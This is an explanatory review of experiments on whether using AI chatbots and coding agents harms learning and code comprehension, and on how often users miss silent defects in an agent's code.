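*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. During the practice, some classes used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, others used a tutor version of it, and the rest had only their books and notes. The tutor version had the correct solution to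 each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with books and notes, and students with the tutor version scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot students scored 17% lower than the students who had never had AI, while the tutor students did about as well as that group.

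This 17% is a relative figure, unlike Shen and Tamkin's. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students without AI averaged 32 out of 100 on the exam, and those given the plain chatbot scored about five marks less. Measured against the spread of scores, that loss is about a quarter of the one in the Trio experiment.

When Bastani and colleagues asked the chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, so its errors might have misled the students. To test this, they checked whether students did worse on exam problems when the chatbot often failed on the matching practice problem. The chatbot's errors lowered practice marks a great deal but seemed to do little further harm to exam marks. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had mostly used the chatbot as a "crutch", asking for solutions they should have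 worked out themselves.

Students with the plain chatbot learned less but didn't think they had, and those with the tutor version thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. The tutor version prevented the harm to learning and more than doubled practice marks, but it didn't improve exam results. It also had the correct solutions and was set up not to reveal them, so the trial can't separate the effects of these two changes.

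### Trials in which AI help improved later work

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) report the clearest results in the other direction in *Coach not crutch*, earlier titled *Learning not Cheating*. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as keeping text short and making it easy to read. One group then practised by rewriting a cover letter alone, another practised with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter using the principles, and a third didn't practise. Afterwards, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI.

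Participants who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (d = 0.38), even though they had typed only about a quarter as much. The advantage was just as large the next day. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% expected participants to learn more by practising alone.

In a further experiment with 2,997 people, the AI tool also did better than Google Search and slightly better than personal feedback from professional editors (d = 0.20). But independent readers were no more likely to offer an interview to people who had practised with AI than to those who had worked with an editor.

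Lira and colleagues then tested why the tool helped. Some of the 2,003 people in their last experiment only looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten, without practicing. They improved as much as the people who used the tool. The benefit came from seeing a good example, and learners didn't need to use AI themselves to get it.

An AI model also did the main scoring, rating each letter on the same five principles that the tool applied. Two human raters broadly agreed with its scores. Independent readers also slightly preferred the AI group's letters. In the first of these experiments, readers chose that group's letters over others 54% of the time, compared with 50% for letters by people who had practised alone.

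Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the US, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other group's average of 56%. A week later, again without AI, it was still 5.1 points ahead. Its new essays also scored higher for style and relevance, but the improvement in overall quality was not statistically significant.

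Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this, rather than learning, could account for about a third of the immediate gain.

They also used chat records to divide the AI users into those who mainly worked with the AI, often asking it to explain things, and those who had it do the work. The second group wrote much better essays than the control group while using AI, but a week later the advantage was gone. The first group kept more of its gain on the tests. As in the Trio experiment, the students had chosen how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

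Other trials have found little effect either way. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a randomised experiment from 2026, found that some of the benefit of AI carried over to a follow-up exercise without it, with no sign of harm. But the follow-up came immediately and didn't test the same skills on a new task, so it isn't evidence of lasting skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game better with AI help but had no reliable advantage when they played without it. Those who did better with the AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). Even so, people who had been given AI rated their unassisted play as more successful than people who had never had it did.

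### Why the results differ

The trials compare AI help with very different kinds of practice. In the cover-letter experiment, people who practised alone did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all. A few minutes of rewriting without an example to follow had taught them almost nothing, so people who used AI instead missed little learning. The programmers without AI, by contrast, learned from error messages, and people doing fractions saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong. In those trials, people who let the AI do the work missed practice that would have taught them something.

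Learners can also learn more from some answers than from others. A well-written cover letter shows what a good letter looks like, but the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to solve it, and working code may not make clear why it works. Lira and colleagues doubt that their result extends to mathematics or programming, but it might in some cases. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which people who had learned programming with AI were better at modifying code a week later.

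The Middlebury students spent as long on the task with AI as without it, but they spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes point out that their result therefore measures learning per minute of study. Many people use AI to finish sooner, so they could learn more per minute but less in total. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which is closer to how people work in a busy job.

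Having a reason to learn probably helps, but it doesn't seem to be enough. The Middlebury students could win money for correct test answers. Yet the Turkish students' exam marks counted towards their final grades, and those with the plain chatbot still learned less. The programmers also knew that a quiz was coming. In the pattern-copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, warning people about a test almost removed the harm from offloading, but a warning may help less when people learn the skill by doing the work.

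In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to change how much people used AI by varying the number of points they had to give up for it. The 124 participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could give up a small number of points to reveal part of the answer. People used the help more when it required fewer points. The rate at which they solved puzzles alone improved most in the group with no AI and least in the group that gave up the fewest points per use. The researchers expected this difference, but the statistical evidence for it was weak. People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, but improvement was not associated with how often they asked.

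That agrees with the usage patterns in the other studies, but it has the same weakness, because people chose for themselves how long to think before asking. Trials that randomly assign the kind of help provide better evidence. The Turkish trial did this with its two chatbots, and so did a three-month study of chess clubs described by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication. Players who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while players who got help only at times set by the system improved by 64%. This suggests that unlimited help is a poor way to teach chess, although it doesn't show whether those players would have done better with no AI.

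Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, which averaged a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. This doesn't show that ordinary AI use helps people learn, because several of the experiments tested AI as part of teaching. Students in those experiments had a teacher guiding them or an AI tutor based on the course text, and people who delegate tasks at work usually have neither.

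### Short sessions, chat assistants and older models

Most people in these trials used AI for less than an hour, and most took the test immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect they found would have lasted until the next day. It might fade as people get used to working alone again, or it might build up over months of use. Tests given a day or a week later are better evidence of learning, but they come from trials in which AI helped. Nobody has checked whether the programmers who learned less about Trio were still behind a month later. They might have caught up quickly once they needed the library for a real job.

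Studies of ordinary use can cover longer periods than experiments, but they lack random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used eleven quarters of records from a commercial learning platform and linked generative AI to less time spent on mathematics problems and less knowledge gained from them.

The trials also mostly used chat assistants. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect, because users wouldn't have to think about what to ask. This probably deserves attention when people are trying to learn the work the agent does for them, since an agent also handles the error messages that seem to have taught the other programmers so much. But it is still a prediction. Balepur and colleagues did give people coding agents, but they tested how well participants understood their own code, not a skill they could use elsewhere.

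The models were also often old. The Turkish students used GPT-4 in 2023, and the programmers and the Middlebury students used GPT-4o. A chatbot that gets half its answers wrong gives students some reason to do the work themselves. A more reliable model would remove that reason, but it could also explain the mathematics better. The model's age probably matters less for the Trio result, because GPT-4o could complete both tasks.

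None of these trials measured the decay of an established skill. Liu and colleagues came closest, since most adults have learned fractions, but 15 minutes is too short a time to forget them. Their control group had also just been practising, so the gap could have appeared without anyone in the AI group getting worse. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment lasting several weeks in which people's accuracy on new questions immediately after using AI fell from week to week. A lasting loss of skill should also have lowered their accuracy at the start of each session, before they got any help, but the paper reports only that this accuracy did not detectably improve.

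The most direct evidence on whether AI use causes skills to decay therefore still comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds another reason to doubt that the Polish doctors had lost skill. The number of adenomas they found per examination didn't fall significantly, and neither did their detection of advanced growths.

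## Experiments on whether users understand work an agent did for them

A programmer can know Python well and still not understand a Python program that an agent wrote for her. Experiments on comprehension therefore test whether people understand a particular piece of work, usually right after they finish it. In the two larger experiments, people understood code less well when an AI had written much of it. The difference was large in one and fairly small in the other, and two smaller experiments found almost none.

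### How researchers measure comprehension

Researchers used to have little reason to test people on their own code, because they assumed that anyone who had written a working program understood it. Oertel and colleagues checked a published survey of 95 code-comprehension experiments and found none that tested people on code they had written, although computing teachers have sometimes questioned students about their own programs. Now that agents can write the code, a program that passes its tests is weak evidence that the person who submitted it knows how it works.

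Four kinds of test are common. For the researcher with the temperature data, they might look like this:

- Recall: she picks out which of two equivalent passages comes from her script.
- Prediction: she works out what would happen to the merged table if she deleted the line that skips −999.
- Planted errors: an experimenter changes a "less than" to a "greater than", and she has to find it.
- Extension: she makes the script handle humidity readings as well, without an agent.

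Recall tests are easy to score, but they mostly measure memory. A programmer might forget how she wrote a loop and still know what it does. Prediction tests are closer to what most people mean by understanding, though a good programmer can often answer from general knowledge once she sees the relevant line. People find planted errors partly by remembering the original and partly by reasoning. Asking users to extend the work is the most realistic test, but their scores also depend on the quality of the starting code, which an agent may have improved. Some researchers instead ask users to explain the work. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) proposes scoring such explanations separately for the process and the solution, which makes sense because a user may remember everything she asked an agent to do without knowing what it built.

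These tests, unlike the Trio quiz, are not meant to measure a skill that carries over to other programs. General skill still affects the scores, because a strong programmer can quickly work out unfamiliar code. A fair comparison therefore has to assign tools at random or have the same people work under both conditions.

### A coding agent against a restricted chatbot

Balepur and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to real delegation. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column.

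Half the students had an agent that edited their files directly, showed them each change and summarised what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code, refused to build parts of the game and gave only generic snippets a few lines long. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Balepur and colleagues gave the second group this chatbot instead of no AI, partly because people in no-AI groups often use ChatGPT anyway. The researchers didn't tell the students that they would be asked questions afterwards.

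The agent group finished sooner and met more of the 15 requirements on the scoring sheet. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code. A language model had written the questions from that student's files.

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent passages is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
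| What is this passage for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this passage changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The four rows average about 67% for the agent group and 84% for the chatbot group. All the differences except the one in the bottom row were statistically significant.

On the question about equivalent passages, agent users scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, so they could barely tell their own code from a rewritten version. The figure is dramatic but not very surprising, since the chatbot users had typed or adapted their code and the agent users had at most read theirs. The questions about purpose are better evidence of poor understanding, because agent users did much worse even though the passage was displayed and nobody had to remember it.

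Agent users may also have had harder code to read. Their main program file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 in the chatbot group, and agent users with shorter files tended to understand them better. In one pair of sample questions, the agent user had to interpret a function that updated both the board and the message showing whose turn it was, while the chatbot user's function updated only the board. Part of the gap in understanding could therefore come from how the agent wrote rather than from how little attention the students paid. That would still be a real effect of delegating, because people who delegate do end up with longer code.

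Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy. That seems doubtful, because both groups got about a quarter of them wrong. They also suggest that agent users may have understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. Students may also have answered from general knowledge. For example, one question was what would happen if they removed the instruction that centred the page, and anyone who has built a few web pages knows that the content would move to the left.

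Every student had taken a short quiz on web programming before the task. Students who did well on it later understood their code better, whichever tool they used. They also built better games in the chatbot group, but not in the agent group, where nearly everyone's game was good. A teacher therefore could not have told from the finished games alone which agent users understood their code.

### Extending the game

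Next, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own games. Both groups now had the restricted chatbot, so they had some help but could not hand over the work. Only 16% said they had expected a task like this.

The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the agent group scored 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. In their statistical model, starting from a better game raised the agent group's score by about 18 points, and understanding the game less well lowered it by about 20. Neither factor explains the remaining 6 points or so in the group's favour, which could easily be due to chance.

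On this account, agent users did better at extending their code because their first versions were better. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse. This matters for programmers who could have finished the first version without an agent, because using one would leave them with a poorer understanding and no better code to make up for it.

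The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned tools, not levels of understanding. Students who understood their code may have been better programmers in ways that a 12-question quiz didn't detect, which would make understanding look more valuable than it was. The confidence interval is also too wide to show that the groups were equal.

### How agent users prompted and reviewed

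Among students who used the agent, scores on the comprehension questions varied with how they accepted its changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 0.777, and the 20 who at some point accepted all the changes with one click averaged 0.664. The six who sometimes sent their next request without dealing with the changes on screen, which accepted them automatically, averaged 0.615.

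Students who accepted changes file by file scored 16 points higher on understanding than those who auto-accepted, but reviewing may not explain the difference. They also scored higher on the background quiz (0.714 against 0.603), and a student who used several methods counts in several averages. The pattern remained when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for background, but they call all these comparisons exploratory, and each group had only six or seven people. Even the students who accepted changes file by file scored lower on average than the chatbot group. Reviewing may be a poor substitute for writing, although students could have clicked "accept" for each file without reading it.

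Almost four in five prompts copied a requirement from the instructions. Since 25 of the 27 agent users did this at least once, their average of 0.654 is close to the average for all 27. Nine students wrote some prompts in technical terms, such as naming the part of the page where a message should go, and they averaged 0.743. Writing such a prompt requires some idea of what the code looks like, so it may be more a sign of understanding than a cause of it.

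The six students who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average, 0.635. Balepur and colleagues write that students who copied requirements understood least, but these six scored slightly lower in their figures. In the Trio experiment, by contrast, people who asked for explanations did well on the quiz. Perhaps the students building the game asked because they were already lost. People can also read an explanation instead of the code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of how developers read code with AI help, some participants relied almost entirely on the AI's explanation, and one reported having "missed a lot of vital information" that they would have found in the code.

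Agent users understood less than chatbot users, and they also rated their understanding lower. Across both groups, students who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher. By contrast, the Turkish school students who learned less with a plain chatbot didn't realize it. It may be easier to tell whether you can follow the code in front of you than whether you have learned a skill.

Most students wanted the agent anyway. Students in the chatbot group, who had not used the agent in the experiment, rated it 3.9 out of 5 as a tool for future tasks and rated the chatbot 2.7. The option of switching between the two scored 4.1. "I didn't have to think at all," one student said of the agent. This preference is reasonable for a toy game that nobody will maintain, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the same students would choose differently for code they had to maintain.

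Balepur and colleagues compared the agent with a restricted chatbot that forced students to do most of the programming, whereas an ordinary chat assistant would have written the whole game for them to paste in. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison between delegating and writing code by hand.

### Finding planted errors

Oertel and colleagues used an ordinary chat assistant and found a smaller gap. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each participant was given three small Java programming tasks, and did one by hand, did one with the assistant, and only read the description of the remaining one. Every solution was a single block of code, such as one that converted percentages to grades. Because each person worked in all three ways (a crossover design), differences in ability affect the results much less than they would in a comparison of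 separate groups.

The participants thought the study was about code quality and efficiency. Their code had to pass a set of tests before they could move on. An experimenter then planted four errors in each person's two programs, for example by reversing a condition or making a count off by one, and asked the participants to find them by reading the code. For the task they had only read about, they searched a ready-made program with five errors.

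| | Written by hand | Written with the assistant | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, adjusted | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People were 20% faster in code they had written by hand than in code they had written with the assistant, and they found 11% more of the errors (8.5 percentage points). Oertel and colleagues tested these differences only in combination, as time per error found, adjusting for factors such as experience and task order. The advantage of handwritten code was only just significant (p = 0.043), and the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38% less time per error. The evidence that people took less time per error in code written with the assistant than in code they had never seen is much stronger (p < 0.001). Prompting the assistant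 and getting its code to work had clearly taught participants something about that code.

Much of the benefit of writing code by hand may come from remembering it. Participants said they had simply remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their handwritten programs, compared with 34% in the programs written with the assistant. The gap might be smaller after three months, when a programmer will have forgotten many details of her code, but no participant waited that long.

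With the assistant, average programming time fell from almost 25 minutes to 14 and a half, while searching for errors took only 30 seconds longer. But participants missed 20% of the planted errors, compared with 11.5% without it, and a single missed error can easily take more than ten minutes to repair later.

People ran their programs and tests about as often with the assistant as without it, rather than using the time they saved to do extra checking. One participant described the routine as "tests pass, zap, done".

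Oertel and colleagues also examined who was slowest to find errors in the code written with the assistant. They measured reliance by the share of the final code that came from the assistant, and low engagement by how much of the task description people had copied into their prompts. People who scored higher on either measure found errors more slowly, and those who scored high on both were slower than the separate effects would predict. This fits the low scores of the agent users who copied requirements. But the analysis was unplanned and included only 35 people, and those who pasted in the description may have been hurried or unsure of Java, which could also have slowed them. Oddly, people who rated themselves as more skilled with AI were also slower.

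The assistant was a fairly small open model, Qwen3-32B. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first try in all ten runs. Five participants said that their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for errors later, much as the programmers learning Trio seem to have learned from error messages. A stronger model would leave people less to repair, so they might understand less, though Oertel and colleagues point out that its code might also be closer to what developers expect.

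### Experiments in existing programs

Programmers spend much of their time changing software that other people wrote. In two experiments where students did this, those who had AI help understood the software about as well as those who didn't.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked 15 graduate students to add two features to a sports website with about 3,800 lines of code. They added the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests code and answers questions in a chat window. Their code passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it, and they finished the first part of the task in half the time with Copilot. On quizzes about the website's code, they scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

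Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the website and had seen one quiz. That should have raised their scores, so it may have hidden a loss of understanding. Tiredness near the end of the nearly two-hour session would have lowered them.

A teacher could learn little about what the students knew from their finished work. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 out of 15 on the quiz. Students in the higher-scoring half went back to look at the code an average of 10.8 times after writing or inserting some of it, compared with 2.3 times in the lower-scoring half. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, and the higher scorers 8%. Qiao and colleagues think that going back to the code may help people fit new code into their picture of the program, but they accept that better programmers may simply check more.

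Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, gave 21 students up to two hours to add user registration to an online shop with nearly 250 files. Eleven, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, and the other ten could only search the web. Afterwards, they all sketched how the relevant parts of the shop fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions about it. The ChatGPT group averaged 0.59 out of 1 and the web-search group 0.62. Then everyone tried to add a login function with no outside help. Only three succeeded, one from the ChatGPT group and two from the web-search group.

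Alakmeh and colleagues argue that these averages hide large differences. They call eight students "AI-steered", meaning they depended on AI to understand the shop or plan the change. These students scored 0.36 on comprehension, about half what the others scored. But the researchers had partly used the comprehension results to sort students into types, so a difference was almost bound to appear. Three of the eight were in the group without ChatGPT, so their low scores can't have come from using it that day. Years of relying on AI might have left them unable to work without it, or they might always have been weaker programmers.

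Another ten students understood the shop well (0.76) but tended to get stuck on the details of writing the code, and only three of them finished the registration task. In the other experiments, by contrast, participants could finish the work without understanding it.

### Why the gaps differ

The small experiments don't really contradict the larger ones. In both, students scored slightly lower with AI, and neither had enough people to detect a moderate difference. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads that Alakmeh and colleagues report gives a 95% range for the difference in scores, from 25 points worse with ChatGPT to 20 points better. That range includes both no difference and the gap of about 17 points between the agent and chatbot groups building zic-zac-zoe.

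It probably also matters who would have written the code without AI. The people who did best in the zic-zac-zoe and planted-error experiments were asked about code they had written themselves. Nobody in the sports website or online shop experiments had written more than a small part of the program, so using AI took away less of the experience that builds understanding. AI can also help people find their way around an unfamiliar program. One student working on the sports website said they had used Copilot mainly to search through the code. If this explanation is right, delegation reduces comprehension most when people would otherwise have built something from scratch.

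An agent presumably leaves its user with less understanding than a chat assistant does, because the user handles less of the code. The gap in understanding was wider in the experiment with an agent than in the one with a chat assistant, as we would expect, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to settle the question. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared the two kinds of tool more directly. In this study, 24 developers worked in an existing program with either Copilot's agent or its question-and-answer mode. The agent cut the average time by 62% without significantly improving correctness, and developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision. The study measured productivity, workload and behaviour but not understanding, so it is still an inference that the passive supervisors understood less.

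People may also understand an agent's work better when they expect to be questioned about it. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (Tanaka, Igaki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 students in Japan who used coding agents in a team course. Every week, instructors asked each student to explain their own code contributions and rated the answer from 0 to 3. Students who wrote code without AI got consistently high ratings, but across the class, AI use had no statistically clear link to comprehension.

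Partway through the course, AI use rose sharply in three of the four teams and their ratings fell. The instructors pressed the students who couldn't explain their code. Ratings recovered the following week, including in one team whose AI use hadn't dropped. Tanaka and colleagues think the interviews may have kept students from falling behind. They had no comparison group without interviews, and the ratings were the instructors' own judgments, so this is only a reasonable guess.

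It does fit the pattern-copying experiments, and the people building zic-zac-zoe or looking for planted errors weren't told they would be tested. Someone who expects questions about a finished program can go back and read it, so a warning may improve comprehension more than it did for the programmers learning Trio.

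## Experiments on whether users notice an agent's mistakes

In the planted-error experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants knew that the programs contained errors and that they had to find them. People who delegate work to an agent usually aren't told that the work contains errors. In experiments closer to that situation, users missed many of the agent's mistakes and often felt sure that the work was right.

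A user can miss an agent's error for at least three reasons. A researcher might accept an agent's temperature table without looking at it. She might check the wrong thing, such as whether all the rows are there, when the error is in the readings. Or a user might lack the skill to recognise the error. A new research assistant, for example, could plot the readings by month, see a freezing day in June and attribute it to the weather. A reminder to check would help someone who hasn't looked, but would do little for someone who is checking the wrong thing or can't interpret what they see.

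### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew at least basic Python. Each did six short programming tasks, such as totalling members' charges or building class attendance lists, with a coding agent that wrote a function directly into their file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

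The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment beside the failed checks exposed the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). When a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%). Their average confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one (4.12 against 4.30 in the first half of the session).

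| Task | Silent defect | Found and fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Build attendance lists | Drops members who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report equipment status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
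| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The overall success rate of 39% is a poor guide to how often users miss errors in general, because the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. A different set of six defects could have produced a very different figure. The finding that users were highly confident is probably more reliable, because their confidence hardly varied between easy and hard defects.

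Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so the difference in time spent checking was smaller. Spending longer also didn't guarantee a fix. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the task with overlapping classes and 6.1 minutes on the one with refunds, yet only one person fixed the defect in the overlapping-classes task.

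Participants were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. They rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they fixed. Part of this difference may arise because finding a bug gives people good reason to feel thorough. Still, participants seem to have had some sense of how much effort they had put in, without knowing whether it was enough.

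The participants also wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing. Neither device reliably showed when someone was missing a defect. In another eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 software practitioners code written by human developers and labelled parts of it as AI-generated. The reviewers looked longer at the labelled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex pieces, but scanned it no more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many faults the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

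### Where checking broke down

The refund task shows how people can check an agent's work and still miss a defect. The program had to add a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds, as it did cancelled charges. If a member paid 40 dollars and got 40 dollars back, the code returned a total of 40 instead of zero.

Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily have revealed the mistake in how the code handled refunds. Asking the agent to "check the code" might not have revealed it either. Testing a cancelled charge would have been a sensible check of a real requirement, but the code handled cancellations correctly. To find the mistake by testing, a participant had to try a refund and realise that 40 was the wrong answer. She then had to change how the code handled refunds and test it again. She could also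 have found the mistake by reading the code.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 attempts through these steps. In 43 of the attempts, the defect was still in the code at the end. The researchers did not sort these failures into the three causes used here, but their counts make a rough sorting possible.

| What the participant did | Attempts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 | Not looking |
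| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | Looking at the wrong thing |
| Tested a real requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 | Looking at the wrong thing |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 | Lacking the skill to recognise it |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 | None of these, since they noticed it |

Most of the failures came from checking the wrong thing. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants made at least one check beyond the required ones, so few of them simply accepted the code. One participant described copying the instructions to the agent and asking it to handle edge cases, the unusual inputs on which programs often fail, which left the agent to do the checking as well as the programming. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, tested this, and found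 that the code failed.

The causes overlap, however. Someone may rerun the supplied example because they can't think of a better test, or because they don't think a better one is worth the effort. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and they would check more when the stakes were high. People are also likely to check more carefully in a laboratory, wearing eye-tracking glasses, than at their own desks. Not looking may therefore explain a larger share of missed errors in ordinary work than in the laboratory.

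After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had actually worked. In the next three, they fixed 51% of the silent defects (18 of 35), up from 28% (10 of 36). They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed a real requirement of the task (63%, up from 50%), and they recognised the defect more often (54%, up from 31%). Only the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant after adjusting for the task. Learning that they had missed something may have taught participants where to look, although practice on the first three tasks could also have helped. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

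### Programming skill and experience with agents

Programmers who rated themselves more skilled caught more silent defects. The success rate was 17% among the six beginners, 39% among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% among the seven advanced ones. The beginner and advanced groups are small, and the evidence for the trend is modest (p = 0.041), but the pattern supports the worry that people who lose skill, or never gain it, will be worse at supervising an agent. Less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident, so they had little warning that the task was beyond their skill.

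People who often used agents were no better at finding an agent's mistakes than people who rarely used them. Practice in delegating doesn't seem to teach this skill, perhaps because users rarely learn which mistakes they missed. Frequent users were no worse either, but because people choose how much to use agents, this isn't good evidence that using them leaves skill intact.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers recognize errors when they have to judge every output and so can't miss one by not looking. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true of a program's result, such as "the list is in order". Some developers hope that people can check these short statements instead of reading everything an AI writes. In an online survey, 86 Python programmers each saw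 ten functions with AI-written assertions and judged whether each assertion was correct.

The programmers correctly identified 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about the same in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. They took an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

One function in the survey returned the elements that two lists have in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but kept duplicates from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned a single 1, but the assertion failed because it required two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. To catch the mistake, programmers had to think of a list with a repeated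 number, much as participants in the refund task had to think of a refund.

Plain-English explanations didn't improve programmers' accuracy. Programmers were more confident when an explanation left out part of what the assertion required than when they had no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5), and they were less accurate than with a complete explanation. An agent's summary of its own work may therefore reassure users without helping them judge that work.

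In this experiment, neither years of experience nor Python expertise predicted accuracy, which seems to conflict with the result from Dissanayake and colleagues. Programming skill may help more when people can choose what to test and run the code than when they have to judge a dense line of logic by reading it. The trend among 36 people may also have been partly due to chance. In both experiments, experienced programmers missed many errors, so skill seems at best to reduce the problem.

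### After a visible failure

A failed check shows users that something is wrong and often where to start. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) used failed tests to teach debugging to 917 students in an introductory programming course. When a chat assistant produced correct code, the course software added a small bug before students saw the code, then showed them which test had failed. Students more often edited the code themselves, and more often succeeded on their next attempt, after these planted bugs than after failures that came from their own prompts. The course had also warned them that the assistant was likely to make mistakes. With a silent defect, users have neither a failed test nor a warning to help them.

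Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that a visible failure also makes people more careful with the agent's next piece of work, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). This fits the older research on complacency, but the drop after a single success is surprisingly steep.

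The evidence for it is weak. The 24 attempts came from 12 people and the 11 attempts from six, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Participants' overall success rate on silent defects was about the same before the visible failure (39%) as after it (40%). If a failure made people alert and the alertness then faded, their success rate should have returned to about 39%. It fell to 9%, which suggests that chance or harder tasks also played a part, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

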